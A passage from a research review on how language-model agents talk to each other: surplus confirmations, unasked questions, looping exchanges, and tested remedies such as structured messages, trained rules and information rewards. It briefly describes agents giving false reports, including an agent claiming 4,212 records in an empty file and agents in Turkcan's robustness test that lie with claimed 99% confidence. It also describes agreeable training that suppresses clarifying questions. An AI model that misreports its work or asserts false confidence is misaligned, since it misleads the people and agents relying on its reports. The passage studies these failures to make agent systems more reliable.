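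The same cause could therefore explain why language models ask people too few questions and send each other too many confirmations. Training that rewards prompt, agreeable answers discourages models from asking questions, which would show that something may be unclear, but not from writing "Got it", which implies that everything is understood. In a chat with a person, the acknowledgement comes with an answer, and the person decides whether to write again. When two agents have settled a matter, neither has an answer left to give, so they send only acknowledgements, each of which may prompt another. The Jinja2 programmers fit this account, since neither asked about the default setting that made their program fail.

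Other evidence fits a shared cause less well. In the resource game, Yao and colleagues found that agents acknowledged each other too little. Some of the repetition that Khatua and colleagues saw came from a prompt that required a final summary. A shared cause is plausible but unproven without a direct test. Such a test would pair the same model with a person and with another agent on the same task, and count questions and acknowledgements separately.

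### Losing track of what the partner knows

Both failures could also come from poor judgement about what a partner needs. Shaikh and colleagues suggest in the 2025 study that models may fail to ask because of limits in "theory of mind", the ability to work out what somebody else knows or believes. The same weakness would lead an agent to repeat a fact that it doesn't realise its partner already knows.

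The 2023 study gives some support to the idea that timing is the problem, because prompting changed how often GPT-3.5 used grounding acts more than it improved when the model used them. When GPT-3.5 was prompted to use more grounding acts, its follow-up questions in the emotional-support conversations rose from 10.8 to 42.3 per cent of messages, well above the human rate. Its agreement with people about where to use each act, measured by kappa, reached 0.26 for follow-up questions, but only 0.05 for acknowledgements and slightly below zero for clarifications. Agreement between two people was 0.36, 0.30 and 0.48 for the same three acts.

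In Peng and colleagues' puzzle game, agents that could share information only on request hardly repeated themselves. This fits the same explanation, but the rule left agents few opportunities to repeat anything, so it would have reduced repetition from any cause.

An agent may repeat a fact because it has lost track of what its partner already has. Software could test this by copying the agent's context just before each message and asking the model, in that copy, whether the partner already has the fact. If the model wrongly answers no, the agent has lost track. If it answers yes and the agent repeats the fact anyway, the repetition has another cause. Asking in a copy keeps the question from changing what the agent writes next.

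### Telling the causes apart

Each proposed cause predicts that a different change will reduce surplus confirmations.

| Proposed cause | Change that should reduce surplus confirmations |
|---|---|
| Copying from the context | Replace earlier confirmations with a single note of the same facts |
| Habit of replying | Train the model on examples in which silence is correct |
| Mirroring | Script the partner to report the same facts without thanks or agreement |
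| Losing track of the partner | Give the agent an accurate list of what its partner knows |

None of these tests fully isolates one cause. For example, a list of what the partner knows puts another copy of each fact into the context. If agents copy heavily from the context, the list could cause some repetition while preventing some, and a researcher who saw no change might wrongly rule out both causes.

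The causes can also work together. A habit of replying could produce the first unnecessary confirmation, copying could make later ones more likely, and agreeableness could keep either agent from pointing out that the matter is settled. The lack of a penalty for sending messages would remove a reason to stop, but it doesn't explain why an agent writes a confirmation at all. Training on text conversations, the explanation Dongre and Hakkani-Tür prefer, could cause several of these tendencies.

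The evidence does show that neither the model nor the set-up alone is enough to predict how agents will talk. Under the same software, some models lost their roles ten times as often as others. In the household experiment, the same model sent far more messages when the set-up changed.

An endless exchange may come from the program running the model rather than from how the model converses. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 68 confirmed failures from a search of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no reliable limit. One program kept requesting a plan from its model until it received one it could read, with no limit on the number of attempts. Checking the code for a stopping condition is an easy first step before attributing such a loop to the model.

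## Tests of remedies

Researchers can also test what causes surplus confirmations by changing one feature of a multi-agent system and seeing how the messages change. They have changed the format of messages, the training of the models and the rules in the surrounding software, but they mostly measured task scores and tokens, and few counted confirmations. One team that labeled repetition found that its training raised scores but did not change how common repetition was.

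### Action, state and result

Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, designed PACT, a filter that shortens each message before it enters the history that the agents share. It works as follows:

1. The agent reads its own material and the shared history, reasons as much as it likes, and writes its output.
2. The output is cut down to three fields. "Action" gives what the sender has done or what the receiver should do next. "State" gives the evidence behind the message, such as a passage or a tool result. "Result" gives what the action produced, such as a fact or a revised plan.
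3. Only these fields enter the shared history. The reasoning, courtesies and restatements stay out.

Without the filter, the shared history H grows by Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ yₜ, where yₜ is everything the agent wrote at turn t and ⊕ means adding to the end. With the filter Π, it grows by Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ Π(yₜ, oₜ, rₜ), where oₜ is what the agent observed and rₜ is its role.

In one example, two agents had to find out which of two magazines started first, and each had half of the documents. The free-form message took about 480 tokens and included a greeting, some hedging and a long passage of private reasoning. The PACT version took about 40 tokens. It contained a request for the founding year of one magazine and a quoted sentence dating the other to 1844. The private reasoning took up about 420 tokens, so no more than about 20 of the 440 tokens saved came from shortening the rest of the message. PACT would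 save much less in a system that already keeps private reasoning out of messages.

The four empty messages in the library exchange show what the filter can and can't do. They might become:

| | Action | State | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, from B | Checking "nineties" | A reported 4,212 records | None yet |
| 5, from A | B to check "nineties" | Conversion finished | 4,212 records in "nineties" |
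| 6, from B | Checking "nineties" | A reported 4,212 records | None yet |
| 7, from A | B to check "nineties" | Conversion finished | 4,212 records in "nineties" |

PACT removes the thanks and the padding, but all four messages still enter the history. It trims each message without checking whether the receiver needs it. Messages 4 and 6 are now identical, as are 5 and 7, so a second program could easily find and drop the repeats, but PACT has no such step.

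Huang and colleagues tested PACT on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two documents. These results are for Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. F1 measures the overlap between the words in an answer and those in the correct answer, out of 100.

| Method | F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained text, full history | 59.5 | 9,384 |
| Free-form text, latest message only | 68.6 | 7,281 |
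| Debate between four agents | 69.6 | 13,520 |
| PACT | 69.9 | 6,704 |

PACT scored far higher than unconstrained text, but free-form messages did nearly as well as PACT when each agent read only the latest one. The main problem for this model was probably the accumulated old text rather than the lack of fields. The fields seem to have mattered more with the larger Qwen3-32B, where PACT scored 61.5 and the latest-message method scored 54.2.

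PACT used 38.7 per cent fewer tokens on average across all the methods, tasks and model sizes. That average includes the debates, which use many tokens. Compared with unconstrained text alone, PACT used 2 to 47 per cent fewer.

Huang and colleagues also removed fields one at a time. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, F1 fell to 64.9 without the action and 65.2 without the state. With the shortest message, which contained only the result, F1 fell to 64.3 and the agents used 12.9 per cent more tokens.

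### Lost closing cues

Before designing PACT, Huang and colleagues compared five ways of passing on an agent's output, including the full text, a brief summary and the work product alone, such as a plan or critique. Two agents could talk for up to eight turns, with the option to stop early. Sending only the work product often gave the best answers, but the agents took more turns and used about three times as many tokens. Huang and colleagues attributed the extra turns and tokens to the loss of the surrounding text, which had apparently helped agents recognise when to stop.

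They did not test this by restoring the cues alone, so something else in the missing text could have mattered. But if they are right, a ban on pleasantries could lengthen a conversation. "That's everything from me" adds no fact about the task, but it signals to the partner that no more is coming. A field marked "finished" could signal this in one word.

The main PACT experiment can't show whether PACT's fields preserve these cues. Agents took four alternating turns whether they used PACT or unconstrained text, so neither group could stop sooner.

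Huang and colleagues also added PACT to two programming tools, OpenHands and SWE-agent, and ran each on 500 software repair problems with Qwen3-14B. PACT cut each earlier turn to a short summary and the tool calls, and left the tool results intact. With PACT, OpenHands solved 115 instead of 97, and SWE-agent solved 121 instead of 128 but read half as many tokens. In both tools the history was mainly one agent's own earlier turns, so the savings came from rereading less rather than from ending exchanges between agents.

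### Comparing message formats

Bai and Shi compared free-form messages with two stricter formats on HotpotQA and a set of programming problems. They used the original prompts, then prompts that one of two programs, MAS-GEPA or MAS-MIPRO, had improved by trial and error. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over four ways of organising a team.

| Format | Original prompts | Improved by MAS-GEPA | Improved by MAS-MIPRO |
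|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Slots filled in ordinary language | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| Slots with a finite set of options | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

Stricter formats lowered the average when used with the original prompts. Better prompts improved results more for stricter formats than for free-form messages, and the stricter formats then did better in one of the two comparisons. A developer who adds a message template without revising the rest of the prompt may therefore make a system worse.

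The messages themselves probably didn't cause the initial drop. In one of the four team structures, agents worked in parallel without exchanging messages, yet their HotpotQA score still fell from 28 in the free-form condition to 20 and 22 in the stricter ones. This may be due to chance, or models may answer less well when they have to fill in a form. In the other three structures, agents passed work down a line, routed it through a coordinator, or exchanged messages once. None of these let two agents keep confirming each other's confirmations.

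*Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of structured message in a simulated supply chain. Agents told their neighbours how their orders would change if conditions changed, for example by 15 units if demand rose by a tenth. Total costs were $4,251, compared with $7,300 when agents shared only their orders and free-form reasons. The structured messages carried extra information, so the savings can't be attributed to the format alone. Costs were slightly higher, at $4,680, when agents exchanged this information as numbers instead of text. The experiment used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024.

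### Sending probabilities instead of text

Agents could also send each other only a set of probabilities. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, begin with a case in which agents that state only their preferred choice agree for ever and learn nothing. Suppose the chance that "yes" is the right answer is

0.5 + 0.20a + 0.15ab + 0.10abc

where a, b and c are each +1 or −1. Alice knows a and c, and Bob knows b. If a and c are +1 and b is −1, the chance is 0.45, so the better answer is "no".

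| Message | If they send only a choice | If they send a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from Alice | Yes | 0.70 |
| 2, from Bob | Yes | 0.55 |
| 3, from Alice | Yes | 0.45 |

Alice doesn't know b, so the terms containing it average out and her first estimate is 0.70. Bob adds what he knows and gets 0.55. If he sends only "yes", Alice learns nothing, because he would have said "yes" whatever b was. If he sends 0.55, she can work out that b is −1 and correct her answer. Only the first of the three agreeing messages in the middle column carries any information, although together they look like growing support for "yes".

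Shi and colleagues then tested the idea on small mazes. Two agents each saw a map with half the cells hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents took turns sending messages before choosing each move. With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, pairs that sent each other their full text responses solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 per cent when it had the whole map. Pairs that exchanged corrected probabilities did better.

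Three of the four models tested did no better when they wrote down uncorrected probabilities than when they named a move. A small program, trained on 100 other mazes with known solutions, then adjusted the stated probabilities to match how often each move was right. This correction at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds.

Some of that gain came from the layout of the mazes, not communication, because the correct move was down or right 97 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the trained correction. The agents that exchanged text had no such help. The result shows that sending more text can fail badly, but it's weak evidence that sending probabilities instead is better.

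*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* reports that probabilities were enough when three agents each read a separate sensor on the same machine, but failed in the connector task, where both estimates stayed at 50 per cent.

### Training on rules drawn from failures

If models confirm too much because of how developers trained them, further training should change the habit. Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026), in *LLawCo*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this with household tasks. They extended PARTNR, the environment that Dongre and Hakkani-Tür used, with an action for talking. Their method has five steps:

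1. Agents attempt the training tasks.
2. The model reads each failed attempt and writes down the main reason for the failure.
3. It condenses these reasons into at most five rules, called laws, such as "Talk when necessary".
4. It selects successful attempts that fit the laws and writes a justification for each action that cites one of them.
5. Zhou and colleagues train the model on these examples, and also put the laws in its prompt.

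The table gives success rates on the test tasks, with the average number of messages per task in brackets. Agents in the middle column could talk but had no such training.

| Model | Silent | Talking | Talking, trained on laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.49 (3.6) | 0.57 (1.9) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.70 (1.6) | 0.75 (1.9) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.59 | 0.60 (0.9) | 0.61 (0.9) |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.64 | 0.70 (1.2) | 0.74 (1.6) |

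Training improved success for all four models, but only the smallest sent fewer messages afterward. The number of messages stayed the same for Gemma and rose for the other two, so sending fewer messages can't explain most of the improvement. The plain-language summary of *LLawCo* lists agents that "communicate at the wrong time" among the problems it addresses, and the timing of messages may matter more than their number. Llama 3.1 8B still did best without communication, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its limited ability to use messages.

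Each model wrote its own laws, which differed on how much to communicate. Llama 3.1 8B's laws included avoiding unnecessary communication, and the number of messages it sent fell by nearly half. The 70B version's laws included sending status updates, and it sent more messages. Qwen's laws also limited communication to what was necessary, but it still sent more messages.

Zhou and colleagues showed more directly that the wording matters in TDW-MAT, another simulated environment, where agents carry objects. The model chose to send a message in 55 per cent of 100 test situations without laws and 92 per cent with them. Replacing "Begin with a Plan" with "Prioritize Immediate Action" lowered the figure to 19 per cent. A trained model's tendency to message is evidently easy to change in either direction, at least in this environment.

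Learning the laws from failures may not be essential. With Qwen3 14B, success was 0.74 with learned laws and 0.73 with laws that people wrote. It was 0.69 when the laws were in the prompt but the model had no extra training, and 0.67 with training but no laws. The number of laws mattered more than who wrote them, since success was only 0.68 with three laws and 0.67 with ten.

Agents in these tasks had to give up another action to send a message, so the experiment doesn't show whether the laws would restrain agents that can do both. Zhou and colleagues also did not count repeated messages.

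### Rewarding useful messages

A more direct approach is to reward each message for what it tells the receiver. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a game where two to four agents choose the best of four options. A table rates each option on five attributes, and each agent sees only part of the table. The game's software records which ratings each agent has, so it can calculate the probability that an ideal reasoner in that agent's position would assign to the correct option.

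The value of a message is the sum, over the listeners, of

log₂(probability after the message / probability before it)

If a rating raises the probability from one quarter to one half for each of two listeners, it is worth two bits before adjusting for undelivered messages. A rating that everyone already has is worth nothing. Each statement also carries a penalty of 0.01, so a needless repeat slightly lowers the reward. An agent that passes on a false rating in good faith loses another 0.01, and one that invents a rating loses a further 0.04. This reward comes close to measuring effective information transfer.

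Chen and colleagues trained three small models this way and tested them on seven other tasks. All three models improved on every task. Qwen3-8B's score on HiddenBench, for instance, rose from 64.2 to 75.0. Chen and colleagues then used the labels of Cemri and colleagues to compare the conversations in three of the tasks before and after training.

| Label | Before (% of conversations) | After (%) |
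|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| Unaware of when to stop | 18.5 | 22.4 |
| Ignoring other agents' input | 26.3 | 22.8 |
| No or incomplete verification | 51.3 | 45.9 |

The agents used each other's information better but repeated themselves as often as before. The reward helps to explain why. Its penalty of 0.01 applied only to statements that contained a rating, so "thanks, that's confirmed" did not incur it. A separate penalty for taking a turn applied equally to every possible message, so it did not encourage the model to write shorter messages or say less. Repeating a rating was also sometimes useful, because the software withheld messages from an ordinary listener 30 per cent of the time.

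This experiment therefore doesn't rule out penalties as a way to reduce surplus confirmations. A fairer test would penalize bare acknowledgements, let agents skip a turn, and count confirmations instead of repeated steps.

Letting agents stay silent may not be enough by itself to reduce messages. In *MUTE* (2026), which concerns reinforcement-learning agents playing team games, agents that could send an empty message still communicated nearly 100 per cent of the time. A direct penalty reduced communication, but less selectively than the paper's own method. When a whole team shares one reward that arrives late, training provides little signal that a particular silence helped. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of work on language-model agents, lists credit for single messages as the rarest kind of training signal.

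*Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (Turkcan, 2026) avoids part of this problem by allowing very little conversation. Each agent first solves a problem alone, and a trained scorer estimates how likely its answer is to be right. The agent with the highest score writes one hint, and agents with low scores revise their answers. In training, the reward for a revision is +1 if it corrects a wrong answer and −1 if it spoils a right one. The reward for the hint is the average of its readers' rewards.

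A group of 32 copies of a very small model answered 70.5 per cent of school mathematics problems correctly with hints and 65.5 per cent when the agents voted without them. Agents do not reply to hints, so a confirmation cascade cannot start. Messages helped when they contained information the receiver could not observe, but scores were about the same with and without messages in two tasks where the receiver could already see what it needed.

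### Limits, filters and silence

Rules in the software depend less on the model's judgement, or not at all. Microsoft's AutoGen, for example, can end a conversation after a set number of messages or when a chosen word appears. In Magentic-One, also from Microsoft, a coordinating agent uses a progress ledger to record at each step whether the task is complete, whether the team is going in circles and whether it is making progress. If the team stays stuck, the coordinator makes a new plan.

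Developers use such rules widely, but there is much less evidence on how each one affects confirmations.

| Rule | Evidence | How it could fail in the library exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | Tested by Li and colleagues: more rounds helped, then did not, on three tasks | A limit of seven messages cuts off the report of the missing author |
| Stop word | Mainly a recommendation | "Confirmed" in message 3 ends the exchange before B checks the file |
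| Duplicate filter | Tested by Peng and colleagues as part of a wider check: redundant sharing fell by half | A read-back of 4,221 resembles 4,212, so the filter drops it |
| Option to stay silent | Tested by Nama and colleagues: fewer needless replies, more missed ones | A can't tell whether B is working or has crashed |
| Loop check by a coordinator | In use, but its separate effect is unclear | The coordinator reads "finished" and accepts it, although the file is empty |

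A duplicate filter that measures similarity of wording may remove the one message that reveals a mistake, because a mistaken read-back differs from the original by perhaps one digit. This failure is easy to overlook, but comparing exact values in fixed fields avoids it. The filter also needs an expiry time, like the waiting period for out-of-office replies.

It is hard to tell which messages are safe to drop, because models change their answers for trivial reasons. If a researcher has a model answer each question with and without a partner's message, and counts a success if either answer is right, the second attempt will sometimes succeed by luck. An improvement is therefore not proof that the message mattered. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, a comparison without the real messages reproduced a median of 76 per cent of the apparent improvement. According to the paper, researchers also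 have to measure separately how much time skipping a message saves.

Other methods act on the links between agents. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) describes AgentPrune and AgentDropout, which remove redundant links or whole agents, but notes that the remaining exchanges still use a lot of computing resources. Removing a link also doesn't help two agents that have to work together. *BANDMAS* (2026) keeps the links and selects which parts of a message to deliver after the sender has written it. PACT applies its filter at about the same point.

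Letting agents share facts only on request nearly eliminated redundant sharing in Peng and colleagues' puzzle game, but it depends on agents asking. In a test from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, the agent that knew which error code mattered was supposed to send it first. A small Gemma model left the code out in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 answers right this way, compared with 37 when software sent as much of the table as would fit.

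### Evidence instead of "confirmed"

Cutting confirmations is risky because some of them catch mistakes. Suppose an agent misreads a figure in one of every 200 handovers, each mistake takes 20,000 tokens to repair later, and a read-back catches nine in ten of these mistakes. The read-back then saves an average of 90 tokens per handover, so it is worth sending if it uses 50. A second read-back can catch only what the first one missed, so it saves about 9. With these invented figures, banning all confirmations would use more tokens than allowing a single read-back. Evidence from Khatua and colleagues' coding pairs that explicitly confirmed who would do what also suggests that some confirmations are worth keeping.

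None of these remedies corrects a false claim, such as A's report of 4,212 records when the file is empty. B needs something it can check to discover the mistake, and a turn limit might even end the conversation before B does so.

Messages vary in the strength of the evidence they provide. A bare "confirmed" gives the receiver nothing to inspect. A pasted function signature is better because the partner can compare its names and default values with its own code. It would have exposed the mismatch that caused the Jinja2 pair to fail. But the model writes the pasted text itself and might copy it from its plan instead of from the file. A tool result that the software attaches avoids this problem. For the library file, where A reported 4,212 rows, a row count from the software would show zero.

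In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, senders chose facts by their labels and a relay program filled in the values, producing messages such as "E017=1". A sender could omit a fact but could not misstate it. This protects only the transfer, and the receiver may still make mistakes. In the sensor task, the Gemma model gave three unusable answers although it had received every reading.

PACT's state field is also meant to contain evidence. F1 fell without the field, which suggests that it helps receivers. But PACT doesn't check that the evidence is genuine. In the table of library messages, B writes in its state field only that A reported the figure. This is honest and makes clear that B hasn't counted the records.

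Turkcan tested a system in which agents check each other's answers instead of trusting them. Four of the eight agents gave the same wrong answer and claimed 99 per cent confidence. If one of them became the speaker, it also sent a hint asserting that answer. Under a majority vote, accuracy fell to zero, and the hint system without safeguards did hardly better. In the protected version, agents ignored the claimed confidence, rescored every solution with their own scorer, and accepted a revision only if it scored higher. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems was 50.7 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent when no agent lied.

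Those agents lied by design, but honest agents that repeat a false report create much the same problem. The protected agents recovered because they examined the solution itself. Their scorer relies on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong, so a direct check is better where one exists. Under one of the laws that Qwen wrote in *LLawCo*, an agent should check that every object is in the right place before declaring a task done.
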